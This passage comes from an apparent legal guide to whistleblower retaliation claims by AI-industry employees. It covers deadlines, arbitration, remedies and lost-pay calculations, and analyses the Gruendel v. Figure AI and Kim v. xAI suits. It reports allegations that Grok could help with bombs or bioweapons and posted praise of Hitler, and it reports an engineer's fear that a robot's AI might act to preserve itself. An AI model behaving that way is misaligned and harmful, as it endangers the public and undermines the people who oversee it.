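|---|---|
| Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | One year, or longer for good cause |
| Section 1102.5, damages | Probably three years |
| Section 1102.5, civil penalty | Probably one year |
| Section 98.6, lost wages and benefits | Probably three years |
| Section 98.6, civil penalty | Probably one year |
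| SB 53's section 1107.1 | Probably three years |
| Public-policy tort | Two years |
| New York's section 740 | Two years |

Section 740 sets its own deadline, but section 1102.5 doesn't, so courts turn to California's Code of Civil Procedure. The code allows three years for a claim based on "a liability created by statute, other than a penalty or forfeiture", as quoted by the law firm Littler. The limit for penalties is typically one year, according to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Pineda v. Bank of America*. Because an employee can ask for both damages and a penalty under section 1102.5, some employers have argued that the one-year limit applies to the whole claim.

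Pepperdine University made this argument against Alex Valencia, who sued about 16 months after losing his job there. In a tentative ruling, Judge Peter Hernandez (2024) of the Los Angeles Superior Court found no controlling authority on the question. He applied the three-year limit to the part of the claim that sought damages and allowed that part to proceed.

Ryan Lokker complained about how Walmart handled goods that had to stay cold. A federal judge applied the one-year limit to his whistleblower claim and dismissed it as too late. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Lokker v. Walmart Inc* (2025), reasoning that damages compensate the employee while penalties punish the employer, so each can have its own deadline. The decision is unpublished and doesn't say which limit applies to damages, though three years is the most likely. Until a California appellate court settles the question,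 suing within a year is safest.

Under section 98.7 of the Labor Code, printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), filing a complaint with the Labor Commissioner pauses the deadlines for going to court until the office decides the complaint. If an evaluator complains five months after her firing and the office dismisses her complaint a year later, she should still have seven months to sue for the civil penalty.

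An employee who sues on time can still lose her case if it doesn't get to trial soon enough. California gives plaintiffs five years to get a case to trial, and a pandemic rule added six months for Teresa Randolph, who brought a whistleblower suit against her former employer, the California State University system. The court set a trial date after the extended deadline, then dismissed her case because she hadn't objected to the date, according to Proskauer's *Sexual Orientation Harassment Claim is Immune From Arbitration Under the EFAA*.

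### A complaint to the Labor Commissioner

An employee doesn't have to go to the Labor Commissioner before suing, but a complaint to the Commissioner is cheaper than a lawsuit, and she can file it without a lawyer. An investigator interviews her, the company and any witnesses, and can subpoena documents. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* describes the investigator as a neutral fact-finder who represents neither side, so the employee has to make her own case.

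Section 98.7 requires the office to decide within a year. If it finds retaliation, it can order the company to reinstate her, pay her lost wages with interest and remove related criticism from her personnel file. If the company doesn't comply within 30 days, the office must take it to court. The office can also ask a judge for a temporary order while it investigates.

The chances of success were poor before 2024, though the 90-day presumption may have improved them since. The office's list of remedies leaves out emotional distress and punitive damages, which matter to an employee with a strong case. An investigator may also have little experience with questions such as whether a model test revealed a computer crime.

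If the office dismisses her complaint, she can still sue. Only employees who complained about workplace safety can appeal within the state system, and they have 15 days to do so. They can also complain to the federal workplace-safety agency, but only within 30 days of the firing. If an employee sues while the state investigation is open, the Commissioner may close it.

A complaint to the Labor Commissioner therefore makes most sense for an employee who has lost too little to interest a lawyer, or whose arbitration agreement would keep her out of court. The Labor Commissioner hasn't signed that agreement, so it shouldn't stop the office from investigating. The public can request information the office collects, although witnesses' names normally stay confidential. An employee who misses the one-year deadline may still be able to sue, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's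 *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint* (2026).

Section 740 has no similar procedure, so an employee in New York goes straight to court. She is entitled to a jury.

### State or federal court

Employees usually file these suits in state court because the claims rest on state law. The company can generally move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake and no defendant is from the same state as the employee. A company counts as being from both the state where it has its headquarters and the state where it is incorporated. A Californian's suit against an AI company based in San Francisco will therefore normally stay in state court, but a suit against a company based elsewhere may be moved to federal court, even if the employee works in its California office.

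She might be able to prevent the move to federal court by also suing a supervisor who lives in California. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation by an employer "or any person acting on behalf of the employer", and the court in Hernandez thought this could make a supervisor personally liable. Federal trial judges had decided that it does not. The company would cite their decisions and ask the federal court to disregard the supervisor, arguing that she has no valid claim against that person.

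An employee has several reasons to prefer state court. In a California civil trial she needs nine of twelve jurors' votes, while a federal jury normally has to be unanimous. In New York, the choice of court may also determine how strong her evidence of causation has to be. When state law is unsettled, a federal judge has to predict what the state's highest court would decide. The trial judge in *Lokker* predicted wrongly, and Lokker had to appeal to revive his claim. Almost everything about SB 53 is unsettled, so an employee it covers has particular reason to want a California judge.

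### Why courts usually enforce arbitration clauses

Many employment contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts must enforce such a clause unless it has a defect that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud or extreme unfairness. The Act overrides state laws that treat arbitration clauses worse than other contract terms.

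Section 432.6 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to make staff give up their right to sue over Labor Code violations as a condition of employment. But the California Department of Industrial Relations notes that an injunction stops the Labor Commissioner from enforcing this section against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act. The right to a jury trial under Section 740 of New York's Labor Law doesn't prevent arbitration either, because it applies only if the case is in court.

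Arbitration agreements apply to whistleblower claims as they do to other employment claims. Judge Daniel Crowley (2025) tentatively found in January that an arbitration agreement was enforceable in a case that included a section 1102.5 claim and a public-policy tort claim. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would exempt claims from arbitration only if they were brought under the Act.

### How an employee can resist arbitration

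In California, an arbitration clause that an employer imposes on its staff has to meet five conditions, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000):

- the arbitrator is neutral;
- the employee can get more than minimal evidence from the company;
- the arbitrator gives a written decision;
- the employee can win anything that a court could award;
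- the employee doesn't have to pay unreasonable costs or any of the arbitrator's fees.

Most large companies' lawyers can draft a clause that meets these conditions. The employee can still argue that the agreement is unconscionable, meaning unfair both in how the company got her to sign it and in what it says. The more unfair the signing was, the less unfair the terms have to be. Most employees can show a little unfairness in the signing because they had to sign to get the job, so the dispute is usually about the terms.

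Brendan Potyondy, who managed oil reserves for Pacific Coast Energy, brought the same four claims that a fired robotics engineer might bring: section 1102.5, section 98.6, section 6310 and the public-policy tort. He alleges that the company fired him in January 2024 after he told the SEC that it was misleading investors and told state agencies about safety violations and oil spills. His arbitration agreement came in a 135-page packet of hiring documents. In the Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Proposed Tentative*, a 2026 ruling that was open to change at the hearing, the judge refused to send the case to arbitration. The clause covered "all disputes" between Potyondy and the company, including ones unrelated to his job. The judge couldn't repair it without adding words, which California law doesn't allow.

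He followed *Stoker v. Blue Origin*, an April 2026 appeals court decision about a rocket company. The court objected that an employee would have to go to arbitration even if debris from one of the company's rockets damaged his house. In *Ayala-Ventura v. Superior Court*, decided earlier in 2026, a different appeals court had upheld a similarly broad clause. The employer was a commercial cleaning company, and the court could hardly imagine what dispute an employee might have with it outside work.

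An AI company is more like Blue Origin than the cleaning company, because its employees may use its products at home. If a chatbot revealed a former engineer's private medical questions, a clause covering "all disputes" would send her privacy claim to arbitration too. Her lawyer should look for such examples even though her own case is about being fired.

Another fault in Blue Origin's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law, was that it exempted claims the company itself was likely to bring. AI companies may be tempted to do the same, so that they can sue over trade secrets in court while their staff must arbitrate retaliation claims. A confidentiality term can also count against an agreement. Proskauer's *Gurganus v. IGS Solutions LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary of a California appeal, describes one that could have stopped the employee from gathering evidence informally. Such a term could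 seriously weaken a fired evaluator's case, because she may depend on former colleagues to tell her how others who missed the same deadline were treated.

Arguments against enforcing arbitration agreements often fail. Proskauer's *Santana v. Studebaker Health Care Ctr., LLC* (2026) describes an appeals court that enforced an agreement even though the employer's three arbitration documents conflicted. In a case against Tesla, the trial judge denied the company's request for arbitration because he read the arbitration agreement together with a nondisclosure agreement and found that unfair terms in the latter made both unfair. The appeals court held that he should have granted the request, according to the National Law Review's *Motion to Compel Arbitration Was Improperly Denied* (2026). AI companies commonly use strict nondisclosure agreements, but unfair terms in one may not be enough to keep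 an employee's case in court.

A federal law in force since 2022 lets employees with sexual harassment claims choose court rather than arbitration. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied it to eight people who say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Elon Musk's sexually charged posts. They didn't have to "adequately allege" harassment to avoid arbitration, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The vote was two to one, according to Holland (2026), *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*. The decision could help an AI employee who complained of both harassment and an unsafe model, but it is of little use to one who complained only about the model.

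### What arbitration costs the employee and the public

An employee in arbitration can still pursue her claim under section 1102.5 or section 740. In California, the company has to pay the arbitrator. But she gives up a jury trial, she may get fewer of the company's documents, and courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision, even if it is legally wrong.

The public loses more from arbitration, because hearings are private and decisions usually stay unpublished. Regulators and staff at other AI companies may never learn what the employee warned about. Arbitrators' decisions also don't bind courts. If companies send the early SB 53 cases to arbitration, outsiders probably won't learn how arbitrators interpret "covered employee", and courts will have no chance to settle what it means.

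An employee can limit the privacy of arbitration by filing in court first. Her complaint is normally a public document, and it stays public if the judge later orders arbitration. But AI safety is a small field, and a researcher may not want her next employer to read her old employer's accusations against her.

### Remedies in the two states

| Remedy | California | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|
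| Reinstatement | Available, including by temporary order | Available, in the same job or an equivalent one |
| Back pay (earnings lost before trial) | Yes | Yes, including benefits |
| Front pay (earnings lost after trial) | Yes | Yes, in place of reinstatement |
| Emotional distress | Yes, under section 1102.5 or the tort | Not listed |
| Punitive damages | Through the tort, for malice, oppression or fraud | If the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton" |
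| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation under section 1102.5 and under section 98.6 | Up to $10,000 |
| Employee's legal fees | Yes, if her section 1102.5 claim succeeds | Yes, if the court orders them |
| Employer's legal fees | Section 1102.5 doesn't provide for them | Court may make her pay them if her suit had no basis |

**Reinstatement** is often of limited use, because few researchers want to return to a manager they have sued, and a company can make the job unpleasant without breaking a court order. A temporary order early in the case may be more useful, because it keeps the employee's salary coming and gives the company a reason to settle. A 2017 California law lets employees ask for such an order in a whistleblower suit, and the order stays in force during an appeal (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

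Damages for emotional distress are the clearest difference between the two states. The Judicial Council of California's model verdict form, *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection*, has separate lines for past and future mental suffering. The list of remedies in New York's Section 740 doesn't mention emotional distress, and neither does the workplace notice from the New York State Department of Labor (2022). A New York employee seeking compensation for serious distress may need another claim that covers it, such as one under discrimination law.

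**Punitive damages** depend heavily on who at the company knew about the employee's complaint. Lokker lost his claim for them because he had no evidence that his store manager knew of his complaint to Walmart's head office. In California, an employee needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and has to connect that conduct to someone senior enough to represent the company.

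Civil penalties, which in California now go to the employee, are small next to an AI engineer's salary. The Labor Commissioner's December 2020 summary of its procedures describes the section 1102.5 penalty as payable to the state, but the legislature has since changed this. According to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, the penalty has applied to all kinds of employers since January 2024.

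**Legal fees** often determine whether a lawyer will take a case. Work Lawyers says the right to recover them, which California added to section 1102.5 in January 2021, made many good claims worth bringing. Seyfarth Shaw recalls the objection that it would encourage employees to sue instead of settling. That objection has some merit, because a company's potential bill now grows with every month of litigation. But a successful same-decision defence can still eliminate the fees, as it did in *Lampkin*.

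In New York, an employee may have to pay the company's legal fees if her suit was "without basis in law or in fact". Losing a reasonable case shouldn't lead to this, but an employee who sues without being able to say what she reported or to whom runs a real risk of it.

### A worked example of lost pay

An AI company pays an engineer $25,000 a month and fires her for making a protected report. She is out of work for 14 months, then takes a job at $18,000 a month. Her case comes to trial 30 months after the firing.

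The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3961. Duty to Mitigate Damages for Past Lost Earnings* (2024) tells jurors to work out what the fired employee would have earned in her old job and subtract what she earned, or could have earned, elsewhere. She lost her full salary for the first 14 months and the difference, $7,000 a month, for the other 16.

14 × $25,000 + 16 × $7,000 = $350,000 + $112,000 = $462,000

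That is her back pay, before interest and benefits. If the jury thinks she will need two more years to get back to her old salary, front pay adds 24 × $7,000, or $168,000. A court may reduce this somewhat because she gets the money early.

The company will try to shorten the back-pay period. Suppose it discovers in month 10 that she had copied confidential files, and proves that it would have fired her for this alone. A court that follows *McKennon*, the case of the secretary who copied financial papers, would normally end her back pay at month 10, which limits it to $250,000.

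### The duty to look for other work

To recover back pay for all 30 months, the engineer has to make reasonable efforts to find similar work, although the search doesn't have to succeed. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3963. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the company to prove that a substantially similar job was available, that she failed to make reasonable efforts to get it, and how much it would have paid. If the company proves that she could have had an equivalent job at $25,000 a month from the start of month 7, her back pay falls to six months' salary, or $150,000.

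The California Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Twentieth Century-Fox* (1970) that a dismissed employee can refuse work of a "different or inferior kind" without losing damages. The studio had cancelled Shirley MacLaine's musical and offered her a western instead. A safety researcher could probably turn down a job selling software to advertisers. It is less clear whether she could turn down the same job at a rival lab because she thinks its models are just as dangerous. The jury instruction lists the nature of the work, its pay, its responsibilities and its location, but not the employee's conscience. It also allows other relevant factors, and she could argue that this is one.

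Starting a business can count as a reasonable effort by a fired employee to replace her lost income if she works hard at it, even if the business fails. That should help a researcher who sets up a small testing firm after the labs stop replying to her.

California's appeals courts disagree about whether to reduce a fired employee's damages by what she earns in an inferior job. In *Villacorta v. Cemex Cement* (2013), the court refused to deduct those wages. In *Martinez v. Rite Aid* (2021), another court held that anything the employee actually earns is deducted, however poor the job. The law firm Severson summarises the reasoning as being that a job's similarity to the old one matters only if she didn't take it.

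If the engineer's $18,000 job is inferior, she would get 30 × $25,000, or $750,000, under *Villacorta*, instead of $462,000. *Martinez* seems the better decision, because back pay is supposed to replace what she lost, and she didn't lose the $288,000 her new employer paid her. But a trial judge can follow either court, so her lawyer has good reason to ask for the larger sum.

### Unvested shares

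AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. An employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested. The forfeited shares can be worth far more than her lost salary, and their value is much harder to prove.

Suppose 1,000 of the engineer's shares were due to vest each month, and by the time of the trial she has missed out on 30,000. If they were worth $20 each when the company fired her and $60 at trial, she has lost $600,000 or $1.8 million, depending on which date the court uses to value them. Either figure is bigger than her back pay. If the company is private, the shares may have no market price, and each side will hire an expert to estimate their value.

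The company will say that its share plan cancels unvested shares when someone leaves for any reason. She can answer that she left only because the company broke the law, and that damages should put her in the position she would have been in otherwise. Section 740 supports her argument because it covers "other remuneration" as well as wages. The company has a better argument that she probably wouldn't have stayed for 30 months anyway, since AI researchers change jobs often. It can also ask the court to deduct any shares she received from her new employer, which may be just as hard to value.

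In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He claims this breached the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. An employee can bring such a claim without having made a protected report, but the company can reply that an at-will employee has no right to keep the job until the next vesting date.

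## Gruendel v. Figure AI: a robot safety engineer's claim

Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on November 21, 2025 in the federal court for Northern California. He claims that Figure fired him abruptly, days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance. His warnings were partly about risks to his own colleagues, unlike the many warnings about AI products that concern people outside the company, which California law often leaves unprotected.

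### What Gruendel alleges

Figure's executives told Gruendel that safety was a top priority when they offered him the job in August 2024, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post based on the court filing. He had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, including work at Amazon. He officially started on October 7.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel says he found in his first week that Figure had no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor who knew chip manufacturing, not robots. Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety roadmap but told Gruendel they disliked written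 product requirements. He replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety and worried him. A vice president allegedly said the company would not follow his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

In early 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a second roadmap and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. Gruendel then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply.

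On July 28, 2025, Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the force was twenty times the pain threshold in ISO 15066, a standard for robots that work alongside people. It was also more than double the 890 newtons that Gruendel says would fracture an adult's skull. The next day, a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000 annual raise and praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure".

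Gruendel then wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury on humans". Adcock didn't answer. Gruendel told Edelberg that Figure had to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots". He also describes two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its stainless-steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

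Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop that would let staff halt a robot. He says Figure cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the project and quit trying to get the stop certified. He also says Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

Figure had shown investors a detailed safety plan, which they liked. Gruendel also alleges that Edelberg cut the plan back after the funding round closed. Gruendel says he warned the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Press accounts of the complaint don't give the date of his warning.

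Gruendel says he lost authority inside the company starting in mid-August. On September 2, the vice president who had praised him in July fired him. The official reason was a "change in business direction". After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had fired him for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

### The claims he chose

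Gruendel brings three claims under California law: section 1102.5, section 98.6 and the public-policy tort. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by a French law firm, reports that he wants lost pay and benefits, damages for harm to his career, statutory penalties, punitive damages and legal fees.

Neither DDG nor DigiconAsia lists a claim under section 6310, the workplace-safety provision. This is surprising because section 6310 protects employees who raise safety concerns, such as an engineer who says that robots nearly hit his colleagues, and it requires only a good-faith complaint. His lawyers may have thought that section 98.6 also covered his complaint and gave him the 90-day presumption of retaliation. That plan is reasonable if the court agrees that section 98.6 applies to a safety complaint. If it doesn't, a section 6310 claim would help him,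 and he could ask the judge for permission to add one.

SB 53 doesn't cover Gruendel's claim. It took effect four months after Figure fired him, and a robot that might injure people one at a time doesn't pose a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

### Danger to workers

Gruendel's warnings about danger to staff are the easiest to connect to a law. According to DigiconAsia, he relies on federal workplace-safety rules. The federal government has no workplace standard specifically for robots, so he would probably have to rely on employers' general duty to protect staff from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously hurt them. California law is more precise and requires employers to have a written programme for finding and correcting hazards and investigating injuries. If Figure had no formal procedures in October 2024, he may have described a violation in his first week, before he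 had tested anything.

The test results, including the skull-fracture figure, show a hazard only if people were within the robot's reach. ISO 15066 is a voluntary standard, and an industrial robot in a locked cage can hit far harder than it allows without endangering anyone. Gruendel says people were within reach and lacked barriers, training and reliable emergency stops. His message to Edelberg about moving staff away from the robots is a better report than his message to Adcock, at least as Gizmodo quotes them, because it describes conditions in the workplace and not just what the machine can do. The refrigerator incident is even better evidence because it had already happened, and an employee standing a little to one side could have died.

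Finding hazards was Gruendel's job, and he complained only inside the company, but neither fact weakens his claim. Figure would do better to argue that it and Gruendel simply disagreed about how much safety engineering a prototype needs. Some of the dispute does sound like that, since whether to write down product requirements is a management choice and an emergency stop can be safe enough without a certificate. Gruendel would answer that keeping staff out of a robot's reach isn't optional, and that he made a written request for it.

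### Danger to future customers

Gruendel's concerns about the home roadmap are harder to fit under section 1102.5. He worried that the robots were too strong for a house, couldn't reliably sense people nearby and hadn't passed the safety certifications they would need to work on their own. He also thought the AI controlling them might hallucinate or act to preserve itself.

Figure had no robots on sale for the home when it fired Gruendel, and in May 2026 Adcock was still saying that household leases would begin soon. Federal law requires manufacturers to report dangerous defects only in consumer products they have already distributed. Gruendel was warning of a violation that might happen later, which section 1102.5 may not cover. New York's section 740 would have suited him better, because he could have argued that Figure's plan itself posed a substantial and specific danger to the public.

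The public-policy tort may not give Gruendel a remedy either, because he would have to find a safety rule for household humanoids comparable to the aircraft regulations that Richard Green relied on.

A federal law also protects whistleblowers at companies that make consumer products. Employees must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, a deadline that passed for Gruendel around March 1, 2026. The summaries of his lawsuit don't mention such a complaint.

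Gruendel can win without the home warnings if a jury accepts the ones about staff, but he also has to prove motive. Much of his story is that Figure was rushing to reach the home market and impress investors, and he was in the way. A jury could believe all of that and conclude that Adcock wanted him gone because of the home roadmap and didn't care either way about the emergency stop. Gruendel would then have proved that Figure fired him for a safety warning, but possibly one the law doesn't protect. His lawyers need evidence that his complaints about staff safety also annoyed someone at Figure. The July and August messages help because the same test results made him fear for both staff and people in their homes.

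### The plan shown to investors

Gruendel can cite securities law for his third kind of warning. Unlike most safety staff, he knew what the company had promised investors and what happened to the plan afterwards.

Even so, a company doesn't commit fraud just by changing its plans after investors have paid. It may commit fraud if its executives never meant to follow the plan when they presented it, or if they dropped it while still selling shares and didn't tell investors. Gruendel says the cuts came after the round closed, but Figure announced the round, which raised more than $1 billion and valued the company at $39 billion, on September 16, two weeks after it fired him. His suspicion looks much more reasonable if some investors had yet to sign when Edelberg cut the plan than if they had all paid by then.

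Gruendel's wording could also weaken his claim. He needs to have believed that the company was breaking the law, and "could be interpreted as fraudulent" stops just short of an accusation. Figure might argue that he was worried about appearances. Gruendel can reply that people rarely accuse their chief executive of fraud outright, and a jury would probably understand that.

Gruendel can base a retaliation claim over this warning only on California law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly protects people who work for public companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects only those who have reported to the SEC. There are no reports that he did so.

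### The raise and the five weeks after it

Figure fired Gruendel 36 days after the impact test and 35 days after it announced his raise. According to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025), Gruendel's lawyer, Robert Ottinger, puts the gap at only a few days because he counts from a later safety complaint to Adcock and Edelberg. DDG says Gruendel gave his most detailed written warnings, about the robot's force and the end of the certification work, in those last days.

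A protected complaint is recent enough for the 90-day presumption if he made it on or after June 4, 2025. The Slack messages about the test meet that requirement. The complaints from his first week are far too old, and the home roadmap probably is too.

The raise makes it hard to believe that Figure fired Gruendel for poor performance. A company can discover in five weeks that it misjudged an employee, but it can usually explain what went wrong, and Figure hasn't done so publicly. The praise also came from the person who later fired Gruendel, so Figure can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of a manager who didn't know his work.

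But Figure can use the raise too. Gruendel had been complaining since October 2024, and the company's lawyers will say that managers who resented his safety warnings would not have given him more money. Employers often make this argument when the same person promotes and then dismisses an employee. It has some force against the older complaints, but much less against those that came after July 29. If the vice president was happy with Gruendel in July and wanted him out by September, Gruendel attributes the change to the series of alarming messages he wrote in August.

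His loss of authority from mid-August could help either side. It suggests that Figure turned against him soon after the Slack messages, and it may itself count as retaliation if the company took away his responsibilities. But it might also show that executives had already decided to remove him before his last complaints. He would then have to rely on the earlier ones, which were still only a few weeks old.

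Figure gave two different explanations for firing Gruendel. In September it cited a change in business direction, which isn't a criticism of him, but by November it cited poor performance. Figure may say that it chose a polite reason to spare his feelings, as employers often do. A jury could believe that, but only by accepting that the company was less than frank with him at the time. The first reason is odd in any case. Figure was moving from factories to homes, where its robots would be near children, and it is not obvious why that would call for less product safety work.

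### What Figure would have to prove

Figure would need clear and convincing evidence for a same-decision defence, ideally documents from before the Slack messages that show missed deadlines, complaints from other teams or a draft plan to restructure Gruendel's job. The July review makes such documents less likely to exist, but they still could, because companies sometimes give praise and raises without much thought.

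If Figure's complaint about Gruendel's performance is that he failed to finish work he had promised, the complaint is independent of his warnings. If the complaint is that he slowed the engineers down by insisting on safety requirements, Figure would be relying on much the same conduct that he says the law protects. The second seems quite possible, since he alleges, according to DigiconAsia, that executives dismissed his requirements as too bureaucratic.

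Figure would need different evidence to prove a change in direction. It could show that it abolished the job, or that it wanted someone with experience in consumer products instead of industrial machines. If it gave the same work to a new hire within weeks, a jury would want Figure to explain what had changed.

Figure can also cite Gruendel's own praise of its safety work. On June 30, 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first, and that he believed it had designed the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid robot market. Figure would argue that he therefore couldn't have believed it was breaking the law. The post weakens his claim only slightly, because it was mostly about batteries, he wrote it four weeks before the impact test, and employees don't usually criticize their employers on LinkedIn.

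If Gruendel wins his tort claim, he has a better chance of punitive damages than many whistleblowers do. He says he wrote directly to the chief executive, so Figure would struggle to argue that nobody senior knew of his concerns.

### The case in court

Gruendel sued 80 days after his firing, well within every deadline. He filed in federal court, although his claims rest only on state law. Figure is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so he is presumably claiming to be a citizen of some other state. If he is not, the court would have to dismiss the case and he would need to start again in state court.

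Searches up to December 2026 found no answer or counterclaim from Figure, and no motion, request for arbitration, ruling or trial date. The searches could have missed filings, because federal court records are in a paid database and newspapers seldom report routine ones. Figure has very probably filed something, since a defendant normally has to respond within 21 days of receiving the complaint, or 60 if it agrees to skip formal delivery.

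A counterclaim or an arbitration request would be worth looking for in the docket. If Figure accuses Gruendel of taking test data or other confidential files, it would normally have to say so in its answer, and the case could become partly about his conduct. An arbitration request would matter even more. It isn't clear from the press accounts whether he signed an arbitration agreement. If he did, Figure would have had good reason to invoke it early, because a company that litigates for months can lose the right to arbitrate.

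## Kim v. xAI: a chatbot engineer's claim

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the Grok chatbot, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, on June 9, 2026, in Santa Clara County Superior Court, alleging that xAI fired him for pressing it to make Grok safer. Unlike Robert Gruendel, who warned about robots that had already come close to hurting people, Kim warned mostly about harm that hadn't happened yet. He claims that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" it would break the law. His case could therefore test whether section 1102.5 protects an employee who predicts a violation.

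### Kim's promotion and his warnings

According to the complaint that Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for him, Kim worked at Amazon and then Scale AI, where he led a project that helped OpenAI's systems detect harmful content. Before joining xAI in April 2024, he asked to discuss safety with Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. xAI had about thirty employees at the time, and Kim reported directly to Elon Musk. He lived in the office for four months and built the platform that thousands of workers later used to collect Grok's training data. In December 2024, xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba.

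Kim says he started complaining about safety that same month.

| Date | What Kim says he reported | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI was giving safety too few resources and too little support | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could give people usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| Mid-2025 | Early results showed that Grok was biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks, and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
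| August 2025 | Grok discriminated against certain racial groups (a written report) | The legal department, with a copy to Ba |
| September 12, 2025 | Progress of the safety project on bias | Musk |

According to Kim, Ba said that "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, that "AI will kill us all anyway". When Kim suggested that Grok might help someone make anthrax, Ba indicated that he wasn't concerned. Kim says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but that Ba ignored Musk's instructions.

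### The Hitler posts and the firing

Kim says that in July 2025, Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4, which xAI was about to release. On July 8, Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk announced Grok 4 the next day, and xAI blamed the posts on bad code.

Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI gave Grok to counter a supposed bias. He had warned that the model favoured some racial groups over others. He says xAI reprogrammed Grok to reject anything "woke", as Musk wanted, instead of fixing this problem. This explanation does not fit well with his claim that Ba was defying Musk.

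Kim then moved to the safety team full time. On Friday, September 12, he updated Musk on the bias project. Musk told him that Ba could not name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks planned to present their work to the company's leaders the following week.

On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, and Ba made Kim end the call. Later that night, Hendrycks told Kim that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, but Musk didn't reply.

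If Kim can prove these events, he has strong evidence that his reports contributed to the firing. Ba fired him three days after he briefed Musk. The reports from July, August and September all fall within section 98.6's 90-day window for presuming retaliation. Ba had a copy of the written report, and the reason he gave for the firing was about the safety project, so xAI would have trouble arguing that it was independent of Kim's complaints.

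Kim also alleges that xAI fired him because it believed he would disclose violations to his superiors or the government. Section 1102.5 covers such anticipated disclosures, and Kim's planned presentation is better evidence of one than most employees have. xAI could answer that Musk had already heard the findings.

A jury might decide that Ba acted mainly out of embarrassment, because Kim was working closely with Musk while Musk doubted Ba's competence. Under California law, Kim could still meet his burden if his reports also played a part. xAI would also question Hendrycks's neutrality as a witness, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

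### The companies' response

Neither company appears to have given a public reason for firing Kim. They didn't immediately respond to Reuters when he sued, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reports that SpaceX missed a New York City Council hearing on AI safety and testified at a later one, on October 16, after the Council subpoenaed it. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government affairs for the company, said under oath that she did not know about Kim's firing or his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Council Speaker Julie Menin told reporters she believed this was a lie. The exchange has little bearing on the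 lawsuit, which depends on what Ba and anyone else involved in the firing knew.

Kim testified at the same hearing that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he worked there. He also said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026).

The alleged pressure isn't in Kim's complaint, but it could be important. His section 1102.5 claim relies only on subdivision (b), which covers reports. Subdivision (c) covers refusals and expressly includes future violations. His section 98.6 claim mentions a "protected refusal to participate in violations", but he doesn't describe refusing anything. If he did refuse an order to bypass a safeguard, his lawyers should ask to add a claim under subdivision (c), despite its stricter test.

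### Does a prediction disclose a violation?

Under subdivision (b), the question is whether a warning like Kim's "discloses a violation". xAI can argue that an employee can't disclose a violation that hasn't happened. The next subdivision covers activity that "would result in a violation", so the legislature could have written subdivision (b) to cover future violations too.

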